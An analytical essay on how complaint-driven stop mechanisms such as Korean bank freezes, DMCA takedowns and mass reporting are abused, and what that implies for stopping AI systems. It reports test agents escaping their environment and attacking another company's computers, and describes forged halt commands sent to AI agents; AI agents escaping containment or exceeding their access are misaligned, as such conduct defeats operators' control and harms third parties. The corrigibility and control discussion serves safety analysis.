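# Abuse of reporting and takedown systems, and what it teaches about AI stop triggers

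## How a complaint can switch something off

Many services switch something off when somebody complains. Web hosts take down pages after a copyright notice, social networks suspend accounts after reports from other users, and banks freeze accounts after a report of fraud, usually before anyone has established whether the complaint is true. People abuse these procedures to silence critics, hurt competitors and extort money. One South Korean case has most of the features of the others. In *판치는 '보복대행'…"50만원에 '그 녀석' 통장 묶어줄게"*, a newspaper article on revenge for hire, Jang (장, 2026) described how a stranger sent 500,000 won (a few hundred US dollars) to Lee Hyun-mi's bank account. Lee contacted the bank at once to return the money, but the staff could not do so because it was a holiday. An hour later, Lee could not withdraw money from any of Lee's accounts. Someone had reported the account for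 fraud, the bank could not reach the sender, and Lee had to pay the family's living costs and the children's education with a relative's card. Other victims needed nearly three weeks, documents and several visits to the bank to undo such a freeze.

### The parts of a stop trigger

A stop trigger is any means by which a party can halt a system, account or service, such as the red button beside an escalator or a bank's fraud desk. When the trigger works by complaint, the complainant is the party who sends the report or notice. The target is the person, account, page or AI system that the stop would halt, and the intermediary is the bank, web host, platform or AI provider that carries it out. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to halt AI systems, Perez (2026) argues that a means of stopping is an institutional practice as well as a technical device, and that it depends on who may stop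 what, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. This section divides that practice into smaller parts to show where abuse can enter, using the Korean freeze as an example.

Someone must have the right to use a stop trigger. On an escalator, anyone present may use it. Under Korea's *Special Act on the Prevention of Telecommunications-Based Financial Fraud* (2023 version, English text from the Korea Legislation Research Institute), a person who has lost money to phone or online fraud may apply to a bank to freeze an account, and in some cases an investigating agency may request a freeze. In practice, anyone who has sent money to an account can claim to be such a victim.

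The threshold is the evidence, or the number of reports, that the intermediary needs before a stop takes effect. A Korean bank must suspend payments immediately once it receives an application and suspects from the transaction records that the account is being used for fraud. Those records include the small deposit that entitles the stranger to complain, so the deposit also makes the complaint look credible.

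A stop's scope is how much it halts, which may be one item, one account, or everything connected to it. The bank's duty to suspend covers the suspect account, but according to Asia Business Daily's *Unknown Money in Your Account?*, a freeze also blocks every remote transaction in the holder's name. A stop can halt more than it was meant to for practical reasons. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of them. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

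The system also has to treat the target in some way while the parties dispute the stop. A frozen Korean account can receive money but not send it, as Asia Business Daily reported of another case. A platform could instead leave a page up until it has decided on the complaint. This default matters because a complainant whose target is already stopped has no reason to hurry the decision.

Restoration is the procedure for switching the target back on. In Korea, the holder of a frozen bank account has to object and show that the account was not used for fraud. Until May 2026, banks had no deadline to respond. Asia Business Daily's *Account Frozen by Voice Phishing?* reports that the financial regulator has since set a deadline of five business days, which a bank may extend if the paperwork is incomplete.

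Finally, the consequences of an error are seldom equal for the parties. A Korean bank that fails to freeze an account after a victim's application must compensate the victim for the loss and risks a fine of up to 10 million won. A bank that unlawfully refuses to lift a freeze risks the same fine, but the Act does not require it to compensate an innocent holder for the days without money. A complainant who obtains a freeze by fraud faces up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won, but Jang found that the police are reluctant even to open a case unless there is an explicit threat or a demand for money. *‘낯선 돈’ 때문에 정지된 계좌···5영업일 내 심사 결과 통보한다*, a report on the new deadline in the Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun, describes an innocent holder in their twenties who refused to pay an extortionist and went months without normal banking.

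### False stops and missed stops

An intermediary that must act before it knows the truth will sometimes be wrong. A false stop halts a target that should have kept running, whether by mistake or because somebody intended it. Failing to halt a target that should have been halted is a missed stop. Both can happen with an escalator. Pressing the stop button unnecessarily can injure riders because the steps halt at once. A missed stop occurred at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. According to Perez, Steven McCluskey fell, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee pressed the button, and he died ten days later.

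The escalator has practically no threshold, so that death had some other cause. Where there is a threshold, lowering it generally means fewer missed stops and more false ones. Suppose a bank ranks reported accounts by the strength of the evidence against them and freezes every account above a certain line. Lowering the line adds freezes and never removes one. The added freezes will nearly always hit both fraudsters and innocent holders, because the evidence against the two groups overlaps. A run of odd transfers at midnight, for instance, may belong to a thief or to a taxi driver. To use invented figures, suppose 20 of 100 reported accounts serve a fraud. With a high line, the bank freezes 10 of the 20 and 2 innocent accounts. With a lower line, it freezes 17 of the 20 and 15 innocent accounts. Missed stops fall from 10 to 3, and false stops rise from 2 to 15.

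Better evidence eases this trade-off because it separates the targets that should be stopped from the innocent ones. Abuse worsens the trade-off because the set of reports is no longer fixed, as the argument above assumes. When people file reports in order to cause stops, a lower threshold also makes each attempt easier, and more of the reports may be against innocent targets.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, made its conditions for removing content stricter in 2025. In remarks quoted by Truth on the Market (2025), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged beforehand that this meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff" but would also remove fewer innocent people's posts. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company had estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It then raised the thresholds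 of its automated systems, in some cases added layers of human or other review, and halved its mistakes in the United States within a quarter. Over the same period, the share of bullying and harassment content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. These figures suggest that Meta reduced mistakes with only a small increase in harmful content, but they are the company's own measurements, and the figure for mistakes covers only one country. Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a spike of sharing in March, and only part of the rise in violent content to the policy change. It also gave some of its classifiers additional signals, and therefore better evidence, so the higher thresholds may not explain the whole fall in mistakes.

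### Abuse and its neighbours

False stops have several causes, and a remedy for one may not work for another. An abusive report is one made to cause a false stop by someone who knows it is untrue or doesn't care whether it is. A true report is not abusive, even if it is malicious. A shopkeeper who reports a rival's real fraud out of spite has sent a hostile report, but the resulting stop is not false. *The Insta-mafia* (Kayser-Bril, 2021) followed a group of teenagers, most of them apparently in Iraq and Saudi Arabia, who used simple scripts to report Instagram users for spam, impersonation or risk of self-harm. One person with several accounts could report a user hundreds of times in a few clicks. When Facebook suspended the account, a member of the group would claim to be its owner, take it over and sell it. Sending many reports against one target, whether as a coordinated group or as one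 person with many accounts, is called mass reporting.

A truthful complaint can still lead to an innocent person's account being frozen. Asia Business Daily's *"I Just Sold Gold" ... Account Frozen as Voice Phishing Accomplice Shock* describes a young person in Seoul who sold gold to a buyer from an online marketplace. The payment turned out to be money stolen from a fraud victim, and the seller's account was frozen. Stolen money had reached the account, but the inference about its holder was wrong, so a heavier penalty for lying would not have prevented the freeze.

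With a forged command, the attacker skips the complaint and poses as somebody with the authority to order the stop. He might, for example, send an AI agent a message that seems to come from the company operating it and tells it to halt. The defence is to check who sent the command; the strength of any evidence is irrelevant. Insider misuse gets past that check because the insider's authority is real, as when a moderator uses the tools of the job to suspend a former partner's account. Logs and a second signature help against that, but a password does not. Real attacks can mix these types. Lee's stranger combined a false report with planted evidence, which is a sign of wrongdoing that the attacker himself places on the target.

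### What it means to shut down an AI system

The effect of taking down a web page is fairly plain, but stopping an AI system can mean several things. A chatbot runs on a model, a very large file of numbers that a company computes in training and then loads onto as many machines as it needs. Many copies run at the same time, each working on different people's tasks. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a set of passwords, that works through a task in steps of its own. Switching "the AI" off may therefore mean ending one task, closing one customer's account, taking away an agent's permissions, withdrawing the model from every customer, or cutting the power to the machines. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) uses "kill switch" in a narrow sense, only for a device that halts a task in progress before any harmful action is complete.

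*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that disconnecting a model on known machines is a practical safeguard, provided that people notice the danger in time, can reach the components involved, and do not create a greater hazard by interrupting them. Even then, other people and systems may already have acted on the model's output. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a shutdown as relatively straightforward while an AI system stays within data centres, but possibly infeasible once copies run on large numbers of personal computers.

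In July 2026, some 1,200 agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke out of their test environment, and about 700 of them attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it without knowing where it came from; OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI, as their operator, could switch them off.

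An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Nate Soares and colleagues gave the idea its usual form in 2015. As *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) paraphrases it, a corrigible agent shuts down willingly when someone presses the shutdown button, has no incentive to prevent this or to press the button itself, and builds only sub-agents and successors that also respect shutdown commands. This last condition is especially important for a system that runs in many copies. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires shutdown only in specified circumstances, because different behavior may be desirable in others, and replaces the button with a shutdown request. It also drops the ban on an agent causing its own shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage one.

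If a request is enough to stop an AI system, it matters who makes the request. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals (the people entitled to instruct it), from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. It describes building an agent that is corrigible and still guards against misuse as an unsolved problem. The forged command in the example above would stop a submissive agent every time. Legitimate control also carries risks. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) warns that whoever holds the channel for corrections could turn a system from broadly beneficial goals to private ones. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks for something between blind obedience and resistance. Claude may object openly, but should not lie, sabotage or try to escape to prevent an appropriate person from stopping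 it.

A corrigible system can therefore object to a false stop that arrives through the proper channel, but it will not protect itself against one. Protection against abuse has to come from the design of the trigger and the people who operate it.

### Why many parties, and what that invites

There is still a good case for letting many parties stop an AI system. The developer earns money while the system runs, and may be the last to learn of the harm, as OpenAI was in July. Control is also divided among developers, cloud companies and the firms that deploy agents, so no single party can reach everything. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. Where a stop had been possible, informational, economic and societal harms mostly lacked someone with the legal or institutional authority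 to act, while physical harms and those involving agents mostly lacked the technical means. The coding depends on the models' judgment of what somebody could have done, so I would not rely on the exact proportions, but the pattern is consistent with too few people having the power to intervene. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at every point where someone can halt it, and emergency authority over the infrastructure it runs on.

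Giving more parties the power to stop a system does not guarantee that one of them will use it when needed. Every rider at Davis station had the authority to press the button. Adding parties also gives someone who wants a false stop more ways to get one. If any of ten parties can halt a system alone, an abusive complainant can try them one after another and needs to persuade only the least careful. Requiring several of them to agree prevents this, but it also brings back the missed stops that the extra parties were there to avoid.

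Older complaint systems have had this difficulty for years, and their settings are rather different. In the table below, the copyright column follows the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, the user-report column follows the practice at Facebook and Instagram that Kayser-Bril described in 2021, and the bank column follows the Korean rules.

| Part of the trigger | Copyright notices | User reports | Bank freezes |
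|---|---|---|---|
| Who may pull it | Rights holder or agent | Any user | Self-declared fraud victim; investigators |
| Threshold | Notice in proper form | Undisclosed; several reports can suffice | Application plus suspicious transaction |
| Scope | Material named in the notice | Post or whole account | Account, plus holder's remote banking |
| State during dispute | Offline | Blocked or suspended | Deposits enter, nothing leaves |
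| Restoration | Counter-notice, then a waiting period | Appeal to the platform | Objection with documents |
| Complainant's risk if lying | Damages for knowing misrepresentation | Breach of platform rules | Prison or fine |
| Intermediary's risk if it does not act | Loss of legal immunity | Varies by country and content | Compensation and fine |

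## Copyright takedown: removal before anyone checks

Copyright takedown is the easiest of the three systems in the table above to inspect, because its rules are in a public statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), and several companies publish counts of the notices they receive. The US Congress passed the Act as a compromise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Copyright owners had feared that fast digital copying would bring widespread infringement, and internet companies had feared that courts would make them pay for whatever their users posted. Under the Act, a service that meets certain conditions gets a "safe harbour", meaning that it owes no damages for its users' infringements. For a web host, one condition is to remove material when a copyright owner complains. The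 host has no duty to look for infringement itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*, so the system depends largely on complaints.

### What a notice must contain

Section 512 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code sets out the procedure. A complainant sends a signed notice to the host's designated agent. The notice must name the copyrighted work, give the location of the offending material, and include contact details. It must also state that the complainant believes in good faith that neither the owner, the owner's agent nor the law permits the use. Finally, the complainant must state that the notice is accurate and declare, "under penalty of perjury", that the owner has authorised the complaint.

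The complainant swears under penalty of perjury only to having the authority to act. The claim of infringement needs only a good-faith belief, and the claim that the notice is accurate is not made under oath. A film studio that owns a film and wrongly accuses a critic of copying it has therefore not sworn to anything false. An impostor who claims to represent the studio has sworn falsely, but the oath deters an impostor only if someone can identify them. The person whose page is removed has to swear to more. To restore it by counter-notice, they must declare under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, and must give their name, address and telephone number.

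Sending a notice costs almost nothing. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, a guide for the public, offers a sample form and explains that a complainant needs neither a lawyer nor a copyright registration. The owner of an American work needs to register it only before suing, so anyone can get material removed without the paperwork a court would require to hear the same complaint.

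If a notice lacks the signature or the sworn statement but identifies the work, the material and the sender, the host must contact the sender promptly, or take other reasonable steps to obtain a proper notice, before it can disregard the defective one. All of these rules concern the form of the notice, and none requires the host to check whether its contents are true.

After receiving a proper notice, the host must act "expeditiously" to remove the material or disable access to it. Section 512 does not specify a number of hours or days. According to the Copyright Office, the time depends on the type and size of the service, and large services generally have to move faster than small ones. A host cannot know in advance how much delay a court would tolerate, and this uncertainty discourages it from investigating before removal.

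In return, the complainant cannot recover damages from the host for having stored the material, provided the host also meets the other conditions. The author of the page cannot sue the host over the removal either, as long as the host acted in good faith, "regardless of whether the material or activity is ultimately determined to be infringing". The duty to remove likewise applies to material "claimed to be infringing", whether or not the claim is correct.

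To keep the second protection, a host must tell its customer about the removal and put the material back after a valid counter-notice, unless the complainant goes to court. This condition applies to material that a customer stores on the host's own service. A search engine has no customer relationship with the author of a linked page, and its protection under section 512 does not depend on telling the author that it removed the link. An article can therefore disappear from search results while it stays online, and its author may find out only when readers stop arriving.

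A series of notices can lead a service to close a user's whole account, because the safe harbour requires services to have a policy for closing the accounts of "repeat infringers". A notice can also be used to identify its target. A copyright owner may attach a copy to a subpoena request, and if the papers are in order, the clerk of a federal court must order the service to identify the alleged infringer. The request includes a sworn declaration that the owner will use the name only to protect copyright. A false notice can therefore lead to an anonymous critic being identified, as well as to the removal of their page.

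### Why the host removes the page

Complying with a notice is voluntary, as the Copyright Office emphasises, and a host that refuses only gives up the safe harbour. Hosts comply anyway because refusal puts them at risk of damages. American courts can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of actual loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

Even a small risk of damages can make removal the cheaper choice. In an invented example, a page earns its host $5 a year, and the host sees a 0.1% chance that ignoring the notice will lead to $30,000 in damages. Keeping the page then carries an expected loss of $30 (0.001 × $30,000), so the host saves $25 by removing it. Keeping the page is worthwhile only if the host puts the chance of losing $30,000 below one in 6,000, or the chance of losing the full $150,000 for wilful infringement below one in 30,000.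 With the minimum of $750 at stake and the same 0.1% chance, the expected loss is 75 cents and the host would keep the page. But small hosts without legal advice can hardly count on the minimum, and these figures leave out the cost of defending a lawsuit.

In this example, checking a notice first saves the host little. Even a perfect check, which would let the host safely keep every wrongly accused page, could save at most the $5 that the page earns. At $30 an hour for staff, that pays for at most ten minutes of checking per notice, even if every notice were false. If only six in a hundred were false, the check would save an average of 30 cents per notice, which pays for 36 seconds. A host that considers only its own finances has no reason to test evidence if doing so takes longer than that.

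The host's financial calculation does not include the author's loss. A page that earns the host $5 may hold months of reporting or a shop's entire catalogue, and the law prevents the author from recovering that loss from a host that removed the page in good faith. Techdirt, a technology blog that has long criticised the law, argues that this structure makes copyright unusually attractive to people who want to silence somebody. In Techdirt's view, the DMCA was basically the only law that pressed websites to remove content on the basis of a notice alone.

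Some hosts have reasons to resist. A company known for deleting its customers' work may lose customers, and a large platform can spread the cost of trained reviewers over millions of notices. Refusing a notice can also be cheaper than complying when the target is worth more to the intermediary. Cox Communications, an American internet provider with about six million subscribers, received 163,148 notices in roughly two years from a firm the music industry had hired to trace illegal downloads. The record companies told the court that in that time Cox had cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified to it. Subscribers pay every month, so cutting one off costs Cox far more than the $5 in the example, and on the record companies' account the result was many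 missed stops.

The record companies sued, and a jury awarded them $1 billion for 10,017 works, or about $100,000 each. In March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the verdict in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), holding that a service is contributorily liable for a user's infringement only if it encouraged infringement or offered something tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is no longer enough. The majority added that the safe harbour is a defence and does not itself create liability. The law professor Tyler Ochoa observes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that lower courts had accepted a looser test, knowledge plus a material contribution, for over fifty years.

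The ruling changes the chance of losing in court, which is one of the two main numbers in the calculation. If that chance fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, the expected loss would be $3, and the host would be better off keeping the page. Two justices who agreed with the result but not the reasoning warned that internet providers now have little reason to follow the DMCA. Lawyers who advise such companies expect less upheaval, at least among services that store content. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026) notes that a platform that hosts and distributes material may still be directly liable, and that a service that profits from infringement it could control may be vicariously liable. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* thinks judges may be much less sympathetic to social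 media and shopping sites than to an internet provider. The law firm Perkins Coie expects most services to keep following the procedure as extra protection.

Early data show no sign that companies have begun refusing notices in large numbers. Microsoft reports that its search engine Bing accepted 99.71% of the web addresses named in proper copyright requests from January to June 2026, and about half of that period came after the ruling. But Bing is only one search engine, and companies may need longer than three months to change their procedures. If many do, they will make fewer false stops but miss more justified ones, because the ruling makes it safer to ignore a notice but no easier to recognise a false one.

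### Looking for the mistaken removals

Since hosts had so much reason to comply without checking, some of what they removed was probably lawful, but for a long time hardly anyone looked into it. The main American evidence comes from *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), a set of three studies. The researchers interviewed and surveyed online services in 2014 and separately examined takedown notices. *The rise of the robo notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015), a short article that previewed the work, drew on a representative sample of about 1,800 requests from the 108 million that Google Search received during six months of 2013.

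The interviews showed that many services could still weigh a notice on its substance and decide according to their tolerance for risk. The basic procedure had held for about a decade, and one entrepreneur described it as written into the industry's DNA. At some of the largest companies, however, there was so much infringement that automated systems sent and processed notices with little room for human judgment. Urban and colleagues also found that surprisingly high percentages of notices were of questionable validity, with mistakes made by both bots and people.

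These findings describe notices from 2013 and concern validity, which is broader than abuse. A program that confuses a film with a book of the same title sends a bad notice without anyone intending to silence the author, and a researcher cannot tell the sender's intent from reading a notice. The findings are still relevant to the host's incentive, because careless and malicious notices arrive in the same form and get the same lack of scrutiny.

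The volume has since grown too large for people to read each request. *A DMCA “Bot War”*, an article on the copyright and piracy news site TorrentFreak, reports that Google Search processed more than five billion requests in 2025, or roughly 160 every second. That is over twenty times the annual rate in the 2013 sample. Google removed about 54% of the links. Another 35% or so pointed to pages that were not in its index. Google blacklisted those addresses, so a complaint can keep a page out of search results before Google has ever listed it. Most of this traffic comes from anti-piracy bots targeting pirate sites that keep changing their addresses. The removal rate would be high if most of the notices were right, but it would also be high if nobody were checking them.

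### What YouTube's abuse rate measures

YouTube publishes more detail than the search engines, since it sorts the requests it refuses by reason. Anyone can request a removal through its public webform, but only approved copyright owners can use the Enterprise Webform or the Copyright Match Tool, which looks for copies of a video. The table gives YouTube's own figures for July to December 2023. The last column is the share of removals that the uploader contested with a counter-notice.

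| Tool | Video removed | Rejected as abusive | Rejected as invalid | Removals contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public webform | 86.30% | 6.17% | 6.48% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool | 94.93% | 0.96% | 4.04% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise Webform | 98.60% | 0.00% | 1.34% | 1.5% |

In 2025, the latest year with figures, reviewers again judged more than 6% of webform requests to be likely false claims of ownership, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. About 295,000 complainants used the webform, and uploaders contested a little over 267,000 of the resulting removals, or 9.9%, which implies that the webform removed about 2.7 million videos. Six per cent of the requests behind those removals would be more than 160,000 attempted abuses in a year through one YouTube tool.

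YouTube counts a request as abusive when its reviewers refuse it and believe the claim of ownership was deliberately false, so its count includes only failed attempts. Forgeries that fool the reviewers are counted under "Video removed". The 2023 abuse rate for webform requests, 6.17%, is therefore consistent with very different rates of fraudulent removal. Of every 1,000 webform requests that year, reviewers rejected about 62 as abusive and granted about 863. If they caught half of all forgeries, another 62 were among the 863, and about 7% of the removals were fraudulent. If they caught nine in ten, only about 7 got through, which is less than 1% of removals.

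The trend is hard to interpret for the same reason. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* gives the share of webform requests that YouTube's reviewers classed as abusive as 8.6% in the first half of 2021, the first period that YouTube reported. The drop to about 6% could mean that forgeries became rarer or harder to detect, or that reviewers changed how strictly they judged requests.

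Counting the removals that uploaders contest also fails to measure how many forged notices succeed. A counter-notice requires the uploader's name and address, which go to the complainant, so a journalist who fears the person behind a false notice has good reason not to file one. Other uploaders contest removals that were correct. YouTube passed on only 21.4% of the counter-notices it received for late 2023 and rejected 75.8%, either for missing a legal requirement or for failing to explain the right to use the material. It gives the example of an uploader who argued that crediting the copyright owner was enough. YouTube also states that it is not in a position to decide who owns a work, so neither figure is based on a finding about ownership.

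The detected rate of abuse on YouTube's open webform is more than ten times the rate on all its other removal tools together. Access seems to matter a great deal, as YouTube itself concludes. Its reviewers may also trust approved complainants more and check their requests less closely, which would lower the recorded rate for them, but this probably doesn't explain a tenfold difference. Restricting access also disadvantages some legitimate complainants, because an independent musician without approval has to wait in the same webform queue as the forgers.

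Approved complainants can still do damage by accident. Content ID, YouTube's automated matching system, compares uploads with reference files that copyright owners supply. A news channel once uploaded public-domain footage of a Mars rover as a reference file, and the system made claims against everyone who had used the same footage, including NASA, which had made it. In 2025, 4,454 owners used Content ID to make about 2.5 billion claims. Uploaders disputed only 0.51% of these, but they won 67% of the disputes, or more than eight million. Uploaders probably won many of these only because the owner did not answer in time. Most Content ID claims divert the video's advertising income and leave the video up, so few of the mistakes are false stops in the strict sense. In late 2021, American prosecutors indicted two men who had allegedly taken millions of dollars in such income by posing as the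 owners of music.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed YouTube's first report but saw it as slanted towards reassuring the big studios and labels, which have consistently pushed for more restrictions. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but it suggests some care with the categories, which YouTube chose. A percentage of requests also counts every request equally, so a dispute over a game clip has the same weight as a complaint that takes an investigative news channel offline.

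### Copies with an earlier date

YouTube's list of common abusers includes competitors, impersonators using false names, "reputation managers" who want unflattering material removed, and "backdaters". Backdating also works against text. The attacker copies the article he wants to suppress onto his own website with an earlier date, then sends a takedown notice claiming that the copy is the original and the real article infringes it. A host that compares the two pages will find identical text and an earlier date on the attacker's copy.

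Mike Burgersburg, who wrote critically about cryptocurrencies on the newsletter platform Substack, lost his whole blog this way. According to Masson, writing on a law school's intellectual property blog, a company called UNFT News copied several of his articles and published them with false dates, so that Burgersburg appeared to be the plagiarist. Each takedown notice targeted one article, but the notices counted together against his account, and after several of them the blog came down.

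Other cases show an organised trade. Many of the forgeries came to light through Lumen, a database that collects removal requests and makes them available to researchers. One Lumen study, cited by Masson, described more than thirty thousand notices as an organised attempt to abuse copyright law. Lumen's *Takedowns* describes a coordinated and possibly automated campaign against articles about a Russian Olympian, which Lumen's researchers found in 2024. In the same year, according to a list kept by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, they reported a large number of wrongful requests aimed largely at local news, and a Latin American centre for investigative journalism published an account of how felons erase compromising news about themselves. In *Copyright As Censorship*, Moody (2022) had already called this abuse of the DMCA against online news rampant.

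The person behind a campaign often has a real grievance about the article, but not one about copyright. If an article is false and damaging, the ordinary remedy is a defamation claim, which takes a lawyer, a court and some proof, while a copyright notice only takes a form. *A Russian oligarch is still trying to erase himself from the internet*, an analysis of one such campaign, reports that businesses and controversial individuals use copyright notices against their critics because of the lower cost. It also describes people who use notices to shut down self-publishing authors for money.

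Some copyright complaints come from companies that do not exist. In February 2024 the British group Tax Policy Associates described an attack on its own website. It had criticised Mogul Press, which it called a fake public relations company, and somebody copied the text and used a copyright notice to try to remove the original. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) blames Google for acting on such complaints. This is a target's account, and the group could not identify who was running the wider campaign. Still, someone using an invented company's name can complete the whole form, including the signature, the name of the work and a working email address, and the company has nothing to lose if the oath is false.

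### A channel removed to order

In late July 2026 the YouTube channel of Monitori, an investigative news outlet in Georgia, disappeared. *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026), an article by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), describes the case in unusual detail. OCCRP is a network of investigative journalists to which Monitori belongs. YouTube explained by email that three accounts had made copyright claims against three videos. One video showed the luxury handbags of a politician's wife, another covered judges under sanctions, and the third covered tax changes that had benefited a businessman linked to the government. A complainant called Ripu Singh had alleged that the videos reused his thumbnail designs and images.

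The notification included the complainant's email address. A Monitori reporter wrote to it, pretending to be a client who wanted another outlet's videos removed. The man who replied, almost at once, asked for a link so that he could quote a price. In later chats he said he worked from India, his "agency" charged between $3,000 and $5,000, and clients found him by referral. He said he did not know who had ordered the attack on Monitori because the client had come through another "vendor". When the reporter told him who she was, he offered to withdraw the complaints for $380 per video. He is the only source for the prices and the chain of vendors, and he would not confirm his name.

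A few days later Facebook removed Monitori's page after another false copyright claim, and reporters could not find the claimant's name or email address in public records. Both companies restored what they had removed, Facebook after Monitori contested the claim. YouTube did not answer OCCRP's questions. Radio Azattyq, the Kazakh service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, had also temporarily lost its Instagram page in the previous six months and received warnings about its YouTube and Facebook accounts. The complaints concerned stories on a presidential decree about elections, an activist's conviction, and a company allegedly linked to the political elite.

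Alberto Fittarelli, a senior researcher at the Citizen Lab in Toronto, told OCCRP that copyright complaints are especially effective because other users cannot see them, whereas anyone can notice a swarm of bots in the comments. Clients' budgets may be another reason. If the man's figures are right, a client will spend several thousand dollars to remove a channel that YouTube can restore for free, so a review meant to catch careless complainants is a small obstacle. The client also stays hidden behind the vendors, so even a successful investigation of the complainant leads only to someone hired for the job.

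### Evidence that anyone can make

In each of these attacks, the complainant produced all the evidence. He wrote the statement of good faith, chose the name and address, and, where a date mattered, typed it on a page of his own. An honest owner's notice contains the same items, so checking only that the form is complete lets honest and forged notices through alike. If 6 of every 100 notices are forged and all 100 are in proper form, all 100 pass the check and 6 of them are still forged.

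A check is useful only if forgers fail it more often than honest owners do. To continue with invented numbers, suppose a host asks for proof of ownership that 95% of honest complainants can supply and 20% of forgers can fake. About 89 of the 94 honest notices pass, and so does about 1 of the 6 forgeries. The share of forgeries among the notices that succeed falls from 6% to a little over 1%. But the host also turns away about 5 honest owners, perhaps amateurs who kept no records, and the infringing copies of their work stay up.

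For backdated articles, proof of which came first often exists already. A search engine has visited both pages and can compare its own records of when each first appeared, which the attacker cannot change by editing his website. A host can look up when its customer uploaded the disputed article, but that settles the matter only if the host also has an independent date for the attacker's copy. Neither check helps much when an attacker claims copyright in an unpublished photograph or drawing, because there is no public record of it. YouTube sometimes asks complainants for more information or refuses their requests, and on any reading of its figures it rejects tens of thousands of abusive requests a year. An intermediary with enough money and enough at stake can therefore do some checking, although Section 512 neither requires nor rewards it.

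Other tests of a complaint depend on who made it. Radio Azattyq's reporters traced the copyright claim on their story about the presidential decree to a gamer in Pakistan, whom they found through his TikTok account.

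## Mass reporting: when the number of complaints decides

An intermediary that has no time to examine complaints can still count them. But social networks let almost anyone report a post or an account, so an attacker can inflate the count with spare accounts, a script or a few hundred willing followers. A count can therefore be forged, although it looks harder to fake than a signature, a date or a copyright claim, which one person can invent.

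### From a report to a suspension

A user who reports something usually picks a reason from a list, such as spam, hate speech or impersonation. Software may decide the case alone or pass it to a human reviewer. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found that Meta uses both methods. If Meta disables an account by mistake, the owner can appeal, but only Meta can restore it.

It is much less clear whether the number of reports affects the outcome. Facebook declined to answer Kayser-Bril's precise questions on the record. Instead, it sent a statement saying that it did not allow people to abuse its reporting systems and had invested heavily in detecting accounts "that engage in coordinated or automated reporting". That describes a filter for suspicious reports, but Facebook did not say whether ten reports that pass the filter count for more than one. People who write reporting scripts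 expect some limit on repetition. In 2021, the news site Vice found a script that stopped after about 40 reports to avoid hitting Instagram's limit.

Even if a platform has no rule about the number of reports, it may suspend more innocent accounts when more reports arrive. Suppose reviewers wrongly uphold 3% of false reports and review each report separately. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 false reports succeeds is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. Combining all reports about one item into a single review brings the chance back to 3%, but an attacker can still get many reviews by reporting the profile photo, the cover photo and every post separately.

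### What five reports are worth

The number of reports against a post can be strong evidence under the right conditions. Suppose, using invented figures, that users report 60% of the rule-breaking posts they see and 5% of the innocent ones. A user is then 12 times as likely to report a post if it breaks the rules as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each independent report multiplies the odds that the post breaks the rules by 12.

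If one post in 10,000 breaks the rules, the odds before any report are 1 to 9,999. One report multiplies those odds by 12, which gives a probability of about 0.12%. Five independent reports multiply them by 12⁵, or 248,832, which gives odds of about 25 to 1 and a probability of 96%. The argument for letting the number of reports decide is that several reports can be nearly conclusive together even when each is weak evidence alone.

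This calculation assumes that the five reports are independent. If one person sends all five from different accounts, the platform has only one person's judgment, and the probability that the post breaks a rule is at most 0.12%. If that person would have reported the post whether or not it broke a rule, the reports carry no information and the probability stays at 0.01%.

Viewers who don't report the post are evidence too. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. The 96% figure holds only if exactly five people saw the post and all of them reported it. If 20 people saw it and five reported it, the odds end up slightly lower than they started. A rule that acts on any fixed number of reports is therefore more likely to act wrongly on popular posts. Innocent posts with 100 viewers would get five reports on average, and more than half would get five or more.

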